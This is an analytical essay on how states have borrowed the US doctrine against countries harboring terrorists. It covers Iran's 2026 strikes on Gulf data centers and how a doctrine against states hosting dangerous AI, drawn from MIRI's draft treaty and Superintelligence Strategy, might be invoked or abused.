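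That December, Steinberg, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) made a more careful prediction in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*. They wrote that no country would suddenly start a war just because the United States had given it a "quasi-legal justification", but that a country already leaning toward war might use the doctrine to defend its decision, and Washington would find it harder to urge delay. Their clearest example was India, which had been poised to attack Pakistan that spring before American pressure and some last-minute caution on both sides averted a war. India's finance minister, Jaswant Singh, had already welcomed the new American emphasis on preemption.

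All these warnings were about preemption, not the harboring doctrine. They were good predictions of what governments would say. By 2006, officials in Australia, Britain, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Russia and Taiwan had claimed, or come close to claiming, some right to strike first.

Official statements are a poor guide to military conduct, and some states claimed much less than the United States did. Glaving (2011) points out in a Danish doctoral dissertation, *Can Great Powers Change Fundamental Norms?*, that France, in its military program for 2003 to 2008, contemplated preemptive action only against "an explicit and confirmed threat". North Korea and Iran argued that if the United States could use force preventively, so could they. Both had reason to fear an American attack, so they may have been trying to deter one.

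*The emerging consensus for preventive war* (Dombrowski and Payne 2006) argued that many states had come to accept preventive strikes against terrorists or their state sponsors, at least when the danger was a catastrophic surprise attack. Glaving disagrees. From statements at the UN, she counts 46 states that supported the Iraq war and 81 that opposed it, compared with 90 that supported the Afghan war and 6 that opposed it. Support for the wars is not quite the same as support for the rules used to justify them, but the contrast is very large, and it shows that governments did not accept whatever the United States proposed.

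### Israel's claims before 2001

On 26 December 1968 two Palestinian gunmen who had come from Beirut attacked an Israeli airliner in Athens and killed an Israeli. Two days later Israel raided Beirut's airport and destroyed 13 aircraft. As Glaving recounts, Israel claimed self-defense and blamed Lebanon for hosting the gunmen's organization and allowing it to have training bases. Lebanon replied that it could not be responsible for what two refugees did abroad without its knowledge.

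The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's "premeditated military action" in Resolution 262 and warned that it would consider further steps if Israel repeated such action. The United States voted in favor. Its delegate said that Lebanon was not responsible for the Athens attack and that the raid was completely out of proportion to it.

In September 1985, gunmen killed three Israelis on a yacht in Cyprus. Israel blamed the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and bombed its headquarters in Tunisia, killing Palestinians and Tunisians. According to the UN's summary of the Security Council debate, Israel argued that Tunisia "knowingly harboured" the PLO. The Council voted 14 to none for Resolution 573, which condemned the raid as an "act of armed aggression". Australia's delegate said that even if Israel's account was accurate, "two wrongs did not make a right". The White House used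 almost the same phrase as "knowingly harboured" in its 2002 strategy.

This time the United States abstained. Its delegate, Vernon Walters, said that a state under continuing terrorist attack could respond with appropriate force to defend itself against further attacks. George Shultz, President Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, was then arguing for force against states that supported, trained or harbored terrorists. The United States had moved toward a position that it had rejected in 1968 and that Israel already held. Israel therefore can't have learned the harboring claim from Bush. If either government borrowed it from the other, the United States more likely borrowed it from Israel.

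Israel was not the only example. Glaving describes how South Africa attacked liberation movements' bases in neighboring countries in the 1970s and 1980s, sometimes citing a need to protect territory it controlled from terrorism. The Council repeatedly condemned the attacks.

Other states' reactions to such claims changed more than the claims did. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States fired missiles at a camp in Afghanistan and a chemical plant in Sudan. It told the Security Council that it had repeatedly asked the Taliban and Sudan to shut down terrorist activities. Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Australia supported the strikes, while Russia and Pakistan condemned them. Three years later, Russia and Pakistan supported a full-scale war against the Taliban.

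Glaving concludes that Russia and China supported that war on the condition that all states have the same right. If so, Russia saw from the start how the precedent could be useful, and Putin's threat against Georgia a year later looks less improvised. But the precedent only gave Russia a better argument for demands it had been making since 1999.

### When a precedent makes a difference

A simple rule helps to separate states that merely cite a precedent from states that act because of it. Suppose a government uses force when its expected benefit, B, is greater than the military cost, M, plus the diplomatic cost, D:

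B > M + D

The military harm to the attacking state includes casualties, lost aircraft and the risk of retaliation. The diplomatic harm includes condemnation, sanctions and damaged alliances. A precedent reduces only the diplomatic harm, because it doesn't weaken the host state's air defenses. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that a precedent reduces the diplomatic harm from 4 to 2.

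| State | Benefit | Military cost | Total cost without precedent | Total cost with precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 | Strikes either way |
| B | 5 | 8 | 12 | 10 | Never strikes |
| C | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | Strikes only with the precedent |

State A would strike even without the precedent. State B would not strike even if the diplomatic cost fell to zero, because the military cost alone exceeds the benefit. Only state C strikes because of the precedent. In general, the precedent changes a decision only when the benefit minus the military cost is greater than the new diplomatic cost (2 in this example) but no greater than the old one (4).

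States A and C both struck, and both have good reason to cite the precedent, so a quotation from Bush does not show whether his example mattered. Better evidence is what the same government did when it expected a worse diplomatic reaction.

By that standard, Israel usually resembles state A. Its 2003 strike on Syria is the most plausible example of state C, because Israel had not attacked so deep inside Syria for three decades and could expect sympathy from Bush. But Israel had earlier bombed Tunis, which is much farther away, when it had good reason to expect the Security Council to condemn the attack.

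India resembled state B in November 2008, after gunmen killed almost 200 people in Mumbai. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh warned India's neighbors that there would be "a cost" if they let attackers use their territory. According to Glaving, Britain and Russia publicly backed a strong Indian response. Barack Obama, then president-elect, said that sovereign states had a right to protect themselves, though he advised waiting for the investigation. Diplomatic opposition to a strike was probably as weak as it would ever be, but India still did not attack. Glaving suggests that it considered war with a nuclear-armed Pakistan too dangerous. When India did strike, in 2016, the precedent was 15 years old, so a change in India's military options or domestic politics more likely explains the decision.

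The rule leaves out the possibility that a precedent may also raise the benefit of striking, if voters come to expect their leaders to respond as the United States did. It also leaves out direct American help, which can make a strike easier to carry out even though a precedent doesn't, as when the CIA helped Colombia guide its bombs.

Other states may also have arrived at similar claims without copying the United States. In *The Russian Reversal*, Combe (2024), a US Marine Corps lawyer, asks whether Russia copied its justifications for invading Ukraine from the United States or whether similar incentives led both countries to similar arguments. He thinks American precedents may give Russia some diplomatic or political cover even if they did not change the law.

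*Self-defence as a justification for war* gives a reason to doubt that Russia is simply imitating the United States. It contrasts the global reach of the American war on terror with Russia's operations in Georgia, Crimea and Ukraine, which return to older claims about spheres of influence. A government with those aims would probably have found another justification if there had been no American one to borrow.

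### The cases compared

The main cases differ in what the claimant borrowed, whether its conduct changed, and what it paid.

| Claimant and host | Words borrowed | Legal grounds borrowed | Conduct changed | US reaction | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Georgia, 2002 | September 11 anniversary and alleged link to the plotters | Resolution 1373 | Little; similar demands since 1999 | Opposed unilateral action | Little; won extraditions |
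| Israel and Syria, 2003 | Comparison with the Taliban | Resolution 1373 | Partly; deepest strike in three decades | Declined to condemn | Criticism, but no resolution |
| Israel and Lebanon, 2006 | Terrorists paired with those who shelter them | None distinctive | Larger war, but government mostly spared | Supportive, but wanted Lebanon's government spared | A costly month of war |
| Colombia and Ecuador, 2008 | Charge of sheltering, made after the raid | Resolution 1373 | Landed troops, but pursuit was not new | Helped secretly and opposed condemnation | Apology and over two years of damaged relations |
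| India and Pakistan, 2016 to 2025 | "No distinction" idea, in 2025 | Preemption, in 2019 | Yes; deeper targets over time | Urged restraint in 2019 | Lost aircraft and a missile exchange |
| Iran and Pakistan, 2024 | None clear | None claimed | Unclear | Condemned Iran's strike | Pakistani strike two days later |
| Israel and Qatar, 2025 | Explicit appeal to the American response | Resolution 1373 and the bin Laden raid | Yes; struck negotiators in a mediating state | Objected | Expression of regret and promise not to repeat |
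| Pakistan and Afghanistan, 2022 to 2026 | Close to India's wording | "Unwilling or unable" test | Yes; later hit Taliban forces | Offered to mediate | Retaliation and a border war |

The table does not show the pattern we would expect if the American example had driven these operations. The claimants that borrowed most would also have changed their conduct most, and soon after 2001. Russia and Israel borrowed quickly but mostly continued what they had been doing. India and Pakistan changed their conduct far more, but more than a decade later, when each could learn from the other's behavior. Netanyahu's 2025 strike looks most like imitation, because he named the American precedent and the target was unusual, but Israel had been pursuing Hamas's leaders for years.

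The number of claims also seems low for a precedent that was available to every state. Glaving finds that in the decade after 2001 only Israel, Russia and India claimed a right to use force against states harboring terrorists, and that only Israel acted on it. She overlooks Colombia, but the list is short even with it included. About 11,000 terrorist attacks took place in 2009 alone, though most were small and many had no foreign host to blame, so far fewer gave states an opportunity to make a harboring claim. Still, Spain and Britain claimed no such right even after the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. Glaving suspects that they saw these attacks as part of a war they were already fighting.

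### American approval and legal argument

Glaving believes legitimacy explains which claims other states accept. In her account, a claim is legitimate only if the claimant has suffered a grave terrorist attack, the host is unwilling to help eliminate the terrorists, and the force is proportionate. This fits well with the cases of Georgia, which was acting against the fighters when Putin threatened it, and Lebanon in 2006, where most objections were to the scale of the bombing.

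Glaving's criteria fit the 2003 strike on Syria badly. Israel hit a single camp after a deadly bombing, and Syria was more deeply implicated than Lebanon would be three years later, so by those criteria Israel should have received considerable support. Most of the Council objected instead. Glaving answers that members saw the strike as part of the wider Middle East conflict. That is probably true, but it means they were judging the dispute as well as the legal argument.

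American approval better predicts what happened to a state after it made the claim. Israel avoided a resolution over Syria, and Colombia avoided a formal condemnation at the OAS, but Netanyahu backed down over Doha after Washington objected. The pattern is older than the harboring doctrine. In 1986 most states rejected the American justification for bombing Libya, but the United States, Britain and France vetoed the resolution condemning the bombing.

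In September 2002 the United States opposed Putin's threat against Georgia, an American partner. In October, Chechen gunmen seized a Moscow theater, and more than 100 hostages died when Russian troops stormed it. Putin then promised to strike terrorists, their organizers and their backers "wherever they may be located", and according to Glaving the Bush administration supported him. This claim was much broader than the one against Georgia, and Putin gave no better legal basis for it. The siege had created sympathy for Russia, but the new claim was also much easier to support because it didn't name an American partner as a target.

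American approval only partly explains these cases. Colombia had it but still had to apologize, because Ecuador and its neighbors could punish Colombia themselves. India did not strike in 2008 despite Obama's sympathy. Iran attacked Pakistan without American approval, and the threat it faced came from Pakistan's air force. Approval is also hard to separate from legal merit, since Washington defended Georgia partly because Georgia was cooperating. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, especially as they exclude governments that considered a strike and decided against it.

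Even so, the precedent seems to have helped states friendly to the US, such as Israel in 2003, more than rivals, such as Russia in 2002.

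## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers and its case against the host states

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. This is the closest any attack has come to punishing a state for the AI infrastructure on its territory, but Iran was at war with the United States and Israel and was not objecting to AI. It argued that the data centers served enemy forces and, separately, that the Gulf states had themselves committed aggression by letting American forces use their territory.

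The argument about enemy forces, if true, can make a particular building a lawful target, but the argument about aggression is a case against a government and, even if correct, would not by itself make any data center a lawful target.

### Iran's promise to spare its neighbors

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, while Iran was negotiating with Washington over its nuclear program. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired back the same day at Israel and American bases in the Gulf. The Security Council held an emergency meeting that afternoon. According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, Iran's delegate claimed a right of self-defense under Article 51 and promised not to target the sovereignty or interests of Iran's Gulf neighbors. He said Iran would strike only American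 bases and assets, which operated beyond the host states' control.

Iran had a respectable legal argument for hitting the bases. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that the attack on Iran was unlawful and that Iran's immediate response against Israeli military sites and American forces in the region initially fell within the right of self-defense under Article 51. Marko Milanovic, who had defended Colombia's raid, disagreed about the bases. According to Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026), he thought hitting American military assets in third countries was neither necessary nor proportionate, because most of those bases had played no part in attacking Iran.

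Iran's promise lasted a day at most.

### Strikes and threats against technology companies

On 1 March, Shahed-136 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Another drone hit near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. It is unclear whether the data center was that drone's target. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates the Bahrain strike and one of the two UAE strikes to 2 March.

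Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. On 30 April Amazon still described its UAE region as "currently unable to reliably support customer applications". *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the attacks as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centers.

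On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces behind the strikes, named 18 companies as targets. The list included Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, as well as the bank JP Morgan, the aircraft maker Boeing and an Emirati AI company, G42, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The IRGC called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". According to Quartz, it warned that strikes could begin the next evening and that "for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed".

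Two days later the IRGC claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. Dubai's government dismissed reports of an attack there as "fake news", according to Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026). On 4 April it acknowledged that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of Oracle's building in Dubai Internet City, injuring no one, ANI's *UAE* reported. The confirmed damage to Oracle was minor and does not show that Iran hit a data center in Dubai.

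In early April Iran also threatened Stargate, a $30 billion AI campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is developing with partners. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, said that if the United States attacked Iran's power facilities, Iran would destroy energy and IT facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. The accompanying video zoomed in on the Stargate site, according to TechSpot (2026).

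The United States and Iran reached a deal in June, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Satellite images later showed damage at two Amazon sites there, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

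### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Even if Iran was lawfully defending itself, it could attack only military objectives.

According to Just Security, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action", and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran has not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but the rule binds Iran as customary international law.

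Whether a data center is a military objective depends mostly on how it is being used now or will be used soon. It qualifies if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it only holds personnel records for park rangers. Nor does it qualify just because its owner has a contract with a military or because someone trained a military AI model there before the war.

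Nobody has shown publicly that any military was using the Gulf data centers, and the United States generally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on American military premises. But Amazon and three other companies won a contract in December 2022 to provide cloud services to the US military, and reports suggest that American forces were using Anthropic's Claude Code, which relies mainly on Amazon's cloud, during the attack on Iran. According to Just Security, if a military did use the centers, it was more likely for running AI than for storing data, because AI responds faster when the computers are nearby.

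This uncertainty matters because, on the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt about a building must presume that it is civilian. Iranian state television said the IRGC had launched the strikes "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. If that was the reason, Iran attacked before it knew whether it had a lawful target. Just Security thinks Iran more likely suspected military use, and a strong suspicion can be enough, since the law does not require certainty. The attacker must consider the value of the target, the chance of being wrong and the harm a mistake would do to civilians.

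Iran's argument has some merit. Outsiders can rarely see what a commercial server is doing, so a strict presumption that a data center is civilian when its use is in doubt lets a military hide its computing among banks and delivery apps. But without that presumption, an attacker could call any data center military and nobody could prove otherwise.

Iran's later explanations mostly ignored the test. On 31 March the IRGC presented its threats as retaliation for assassinations, and in July it described the Bahrain strike as retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction. A data center does not become a military objective because Americans own shares in its operator or because the United States has bombed another site. In July the IRGC also cited Amazon's support for American military operations. That support is relevant to the test, but it does not show what the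 two sites in Bahrain were doing.

Iran's case is much stronger if a military was using the centers, partly because its enemies, the United States and Israel, maintain that military use turns an entire indivisible building into a military objective. Under their position, an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh the harm to those servers and use less destructive means if feasible, such as a cyber operation. Under both positions, losing access to a banking app counts as collateral damage only if it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger.

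Just Security concludes that the strikes were illegal if the centers had no military use at the time and almost certainly would not have had one later. The public record does not allow a firmer judgment.

### The charge of aggression

Iran's case against the Gulf governments relies on the Definition of Aggression, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. Under Article 3(f), a state commits aggression if it puts its territory at another state's disposal and lets that state use it to commit aggression against a third state. Iran therefore has to show that the American attack was itself aggression and that the Gulf states allowed American forces to carry it out from their territory.

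Iran's case against the host states depends largely on how American forces used the bases. *Gulf States and Iran* (2026), a two-part analysis in Opinio Juris, distinguishes moving troops, weapons and fuel through a base from launching attacks there. It argues that the Gulf states' conduct could fall under Article 3(f) if they let the United States launch attacks from the bases.

Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the country's evidence in *Neighborhood Converted to Complicity in Violation of Jus Cogens* (2026), a collection of letters and diplomatic notes. Its mid-March notes to the UAE list American jets crossing Emirati airspace to bomb Iran and American drones gathering intelligence overhead. Iran also alleges that American forces in the UAE fired about 100 rockets at Abu Musa, an island that Iran controls and the UAE claims. If this is true, the rocket attack is the clearest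 example of what Article 3(f) covers. But these notes do not mention data centers, and the incidents they list date from 11 March onward, so those incidents cannot explain the strikes of 1 March.

In the notes, Iran accused the UAE, demanded that it stop the use of its territory, and reserved a right of self-defense. These are the first three steps of a harboring claim, but Iran took them after it had begun using force.

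The ministry was inconsistent about whether its neighbors were aggressors. It wrote that international law "puts on a par" an aggressor and a country that harbors its facilities, which sounds a lot like Bush in 2001. It then said that Iran "has not equated acts of its neighbors with aggression" and had struck only the aggressors' facilities, but in the next paragraph it called a state that provides territory an "aggressor". In April Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir-Saeid Iravani, told the Security Council outright that the hosts' conduct "qualifies as an act of aggression", The National reported.

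This accusation is hard to reconcile with what Iran had told the Council on 28 February. If the American bases operated beyond the host states' control, Iran cannot easily argue that the hosts allowed the attacks. Iran could answer that the Gulf states had agreed to the bases and could have closed them. But a government can accept a base for its own defense without agreeing to every war its ally starts.

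An analysis in Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, argues that even if a host state had broken Article 3(f), Iran had to limit its force to neutralizing the specific contribution that the state's territory made to the attack. Strikes on bases that American forces used are therefore easier to justify than "attacks against other infrastructure". By that standard, Iran would have to justify the data center strikes by showing how the data centers contributed to the attack.

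### The Gulf states' answer and Resolution 2817

The Gulf states denied giving Iran any cause to attack them. In January the UAE had promised not to let its airspace, territory or waters be used for hostile military action against Iran. On 28 February Bahrain's delegate told the Security Council that his country had never expected "wanton aggression without any justification". Speaking for the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six Gulf monarchies, he rejected any attempt to justify the attacks. The UAE's foreign ministry later called them "unprovoked" in *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran's Attacks* (2026).

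The Gulf states also cited attacks on civilian infrastructure as evidence that Iran was targeting them as states, not merely as hosts of American forces. The data center strikes support that claim. But the Gulf states' denials were general and came before Iran's detailed notes of mid-March, so they do not settle whether American jets crossed Emirati airspace or American forces fired rockets from Emirati soil.

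On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain drafted it, and 135 other states co-sponsored it. The Council condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on the GCC states and Jordan, determined that they broke international law, demanded an immediate end to them and affirmed a right of self-defense against them. It deplored strikes on airports, energy installations and other civilian infrastructure, but did not mention data centers, Article 3(f) or the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

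Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire failed the same day, with four votes in favor, two against and nine abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026). The ambassador had reason to object that the resolution omitted the attack that started the war, but an illegal American attack would not have excused Iranian strikes on civilian buildings in the UAE.

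The United States cast one of the 13 votes, which is consistent with how claims against its partners have usually fared. Pakistan cast another while it was bombing Afghanistan for sheltering militants.

The attacks also drew the host states and their allies further into the war. On 1 March Britain announced that it would intercept drones and missiles aimed at countries "not previously involved in the conflict". Just Security considered such interceptions lawful collective self-defense. By late July several Gulf states were exchanging strikes with Iran, according to Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026).

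### Rival demands for compensation

In his April letter, Iravani demanded "full reparation" from Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE and Jordan for material and moral damage. He rejected Resolution 2817 as "manifestly unjust".

The Gulf states made the opposite demand in November, when the GCC's secretary-general, Jasem Al Budaiwi, told the Security Council that Iran should pay full compensation for its attacks (Massoud, 2026, *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, replied that the Gulf states owed Iran reparations, according to Press TV's *Persian Gulf Arab states must pay reparations for role in war* (2026). He also warned them not to "reopen the old wounds" of their support for Iraq in its 1980s war with Iran.

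A demand for money has an advantage over a missile strike, because a tribunal could examine the flight records and how the bases were used before anyone had to pay.

### A foreign army as the guest

Iran's case resembles a harboring claim, but it concerned the military of the host states' ally, the United States, rather than a private group. American forces were in the Gulf openly and with the host governments' agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a group like al-Qaeda can commit an armed attack in the UN Charter's sense, but they agree that a state like the United States can.

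Iran also had a more specific rule to cite than Bush had against the Taliban. Article 3(f), which dates from 1974, covers lending territory to "another State" for aggression but does not cover sheltering terrorists. Iran could therefore make its case without the American doctrine, so its use of the word "harbors" is weak evidence of copying.

Complying would also have hurt the hosts more than expelling an armed group usually hurts a state. A Gulf state that closed an American base would lose much of its protection against Iran, the country demanding the closure.

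Amazon's data centers were even less directly involved in the fighting, since Amazon is a private company that was at most selling computing to a military. A host government may not know what customers run on a company's servers. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the responsible unit's access in 2025. UNIDIR warns that arrangements like this could lead a state at war to attack data centers in neutral countries far from the fighting. If hosting the servers were enough to make a state responsible, the Netherlands could have become a target without its government deciding anything. The same problem would arise under an AI harboring doctrine.

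## How a doctrine against states hosting dangerous AI could be copied, and what would limit abuse

No government had publicly adopted an AI harboring doctrine by early December 2026. The nearest thing to one comes from the Center for New American Security, a Washington research organization. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. In early September its author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discussed options ranging from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centers, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026).

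Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war (胡 (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*). He wrote as a private commentator and noted that officials in neither country had publicly discussed this kind of showdown.

Governments have so far used only milder pressure. In August, the United States reportedly planned to tell signatories of an AI partnership that they could not also belong to duplicative initiatives. China's foreign ministry objected that countries have the right to choose their own partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

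### Two texts a doctrine could draw on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence.

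The draft treaty mainly limits training, the process that creates a model. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility.

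Under the draft agreement, states outside it could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. In a separate post, MIRI adds economic sanctions and bans on importing those states' AI services. If a state still moved toward superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. Members could also take these actions against each other.

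The post cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to deal with holdouts. North Korea is a discouraging example, because it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and MIRI thinks a single superintelligence anywhere would be fatal. If MIRI is right, sanctions would not be enough, and the agreement would depend heavily on the threat of force.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) is partly a prediction that states will sabotage any rival AI project that might give its owner military dominance or escape human control. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It describes a ladder of escalation that runs from spying to covert tampering with training, open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities, though it says physical attacks are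 probably unnecessary. It also recommends that governments agree on the rungs, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.

Both texts focus on states that run or permit AI projects of their own, but their reasoning extends easily to a state that only hosts one. The draft requires each member to prevent dangerous development within its borders, whoever is doing it. Like the US harboring doctrine, an AI version would hold a government responsible for what others do on its soil. Its timing would be closer to preemption, because a state would invoke it on a forecast of disaster, whereas Bush acted after the September 11 attacks.

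### Who decides what is dangerous

A harboring claim starts with an accusation, so the definition of dangerous AI matters a great deal. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft uses the amount of training as a substitute.

Their cap would catch many ordinary systems. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the cap. The first was GPT-4, released in 2023. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they admit that their figures are guesses. A low cap is a reasonable precaution if it applies to everyone, but it would also let a claimant call almost any country with a serious AI industry a violator and then choose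 which one to pursue.

The head of the coalition's technical body could also change the cap immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk, but the United States and China would have to approve any change that lasted longer. Some flexibility is necessary because AI methods improve quickly, but it means a host could become a violator overnight without doing anything new.

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets no threshold. A state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Governments may well behave this way, but the test would be useless as a public standard because the claimant's own belief would be enough to justify sabotage.

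Governments already disagree about whose AI is the problem. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry rejected a call by the head of the American AI company Anthropic for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### Presuming the worst

For a harboring claim, the draft's most important provision is in its definitions, which require members to assume that AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Protective actions require credible evidence that a state or company is working toward superintelligence, or is about to, and its aim would normally be the hardest part to prove. With this presumption, a claimant would need to show only that a training run was too large and that the coalition had not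 authorized it. A company that trained a customer-service chatbot without authorization, using as much computing power as GPT-4 needed, would meet both conditions.

The presumption has a sensible purpose, because outsiders can't directly observe a developer's intentions and every accused developer would say it was building something harmless. Nuclear inspectors make a similar inference when they find highly enriched uranium. But weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, whereas large AI companies routinely train models above the cap.

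The stakes also make weak evidence look sufficient. Let *q* be the probability that an accusation is true, *L* the loss if a real project goes ahead, and *W* the harm of attacking an innocent host. A claimant that simply compares expected harms will attack when

q × L > (1 − q) × W, which is the same as q > W / (W + L)

If *L* is 999 times *W*, the accusation needs only slightly more than a 0.1 percent chance of being true to justify an attack. If *L* is human extinction, almost any suspicion would be enough. This calculation ignores the chance that an attack would only delay the project, and retaliation could make *W* enormous. Still, a state that sincerely believed in the danger could justify attacking on very thin evidence, and an insincere one could use the same reasoning. Strict rules of evidence would be the main protection against both, but the presumption loosens them.

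A fairer rule would let the host overturn the presumption by opening the site and its records. The draft goes part of the way by requiring an accused member to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But it does not specify what explanation would be good enough, and states outside the agreement have no right to this procedure.

### What an outsider could see

Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data center, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

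Training can also be quick. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at half that rate would perform about 5 × 10^18 a second and reach the cap of 10^24 in about 56 hours. A data center could break the rule over a long weekend and then return to ordinary commercial work.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if governments can see a good deal of each other's AI projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists but still let rival governments look in. Visibility is probably high as long as the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. A lab that improved its security to stop thieves would also make its rivals more suspicious.

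A state invoking the doctrine would therefore rely heavily on hacking and informants, and would have good reasons not to publish what it learned. Outsiders could not easily tell a real secret source from an invented one, just as they could not check Putin's unsourced claim about September 11 plotters in Georgia.

### What a host could be asked to do

A host can meet a demand that names a site, a limit and a way of checking compliance. It could stop a training run, cut the power or admit inspectors. The draft would require the host to give inspectors access within 24 hours after the coalition's council approves an inspection. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal power to make companies disclose data or change their operations, so they could not always claim that they had no control over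 a foreign tenant.

Other demands would be impossible to meet. No government could prove that nobody in its territory was secretly researching superintelligence. The draft restricts some research on AI algorithms, which a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do, so a claimant could always allege another hidden project.

A state could also use an inspection to steal technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology" if China gets it first. A state with plans like that would want access for reasons unrelated to safety. It would be a warning sign if a claimant insisted on copying a model when records of the chips' activity would be enough to check its claim.

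The draft requires any state taking a protective action to publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This is useful, but the state may publish the statement at the same time as the attack or even after it. The host could learn what it was supposed to do only after being bombed, as Qatar did in 2025.

### From threat to force

The draft asserts that self-defense under Article 51 "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. Many governments rejected a similar argument when the Bush administration made it in 2002. Treaty members could agree to this among themselves, but their treaty could not take away a non-member's rights under the UN Charter, which prevails over other agreements. The threat of pre-emptive action could be valuable even if nobody carried it out. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it gives states leverage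 to demand inspections, but states could use the same leverage to demand other things.

The draft makes force a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But it makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a claimant could argue that any training run lasting a few days qualifies.

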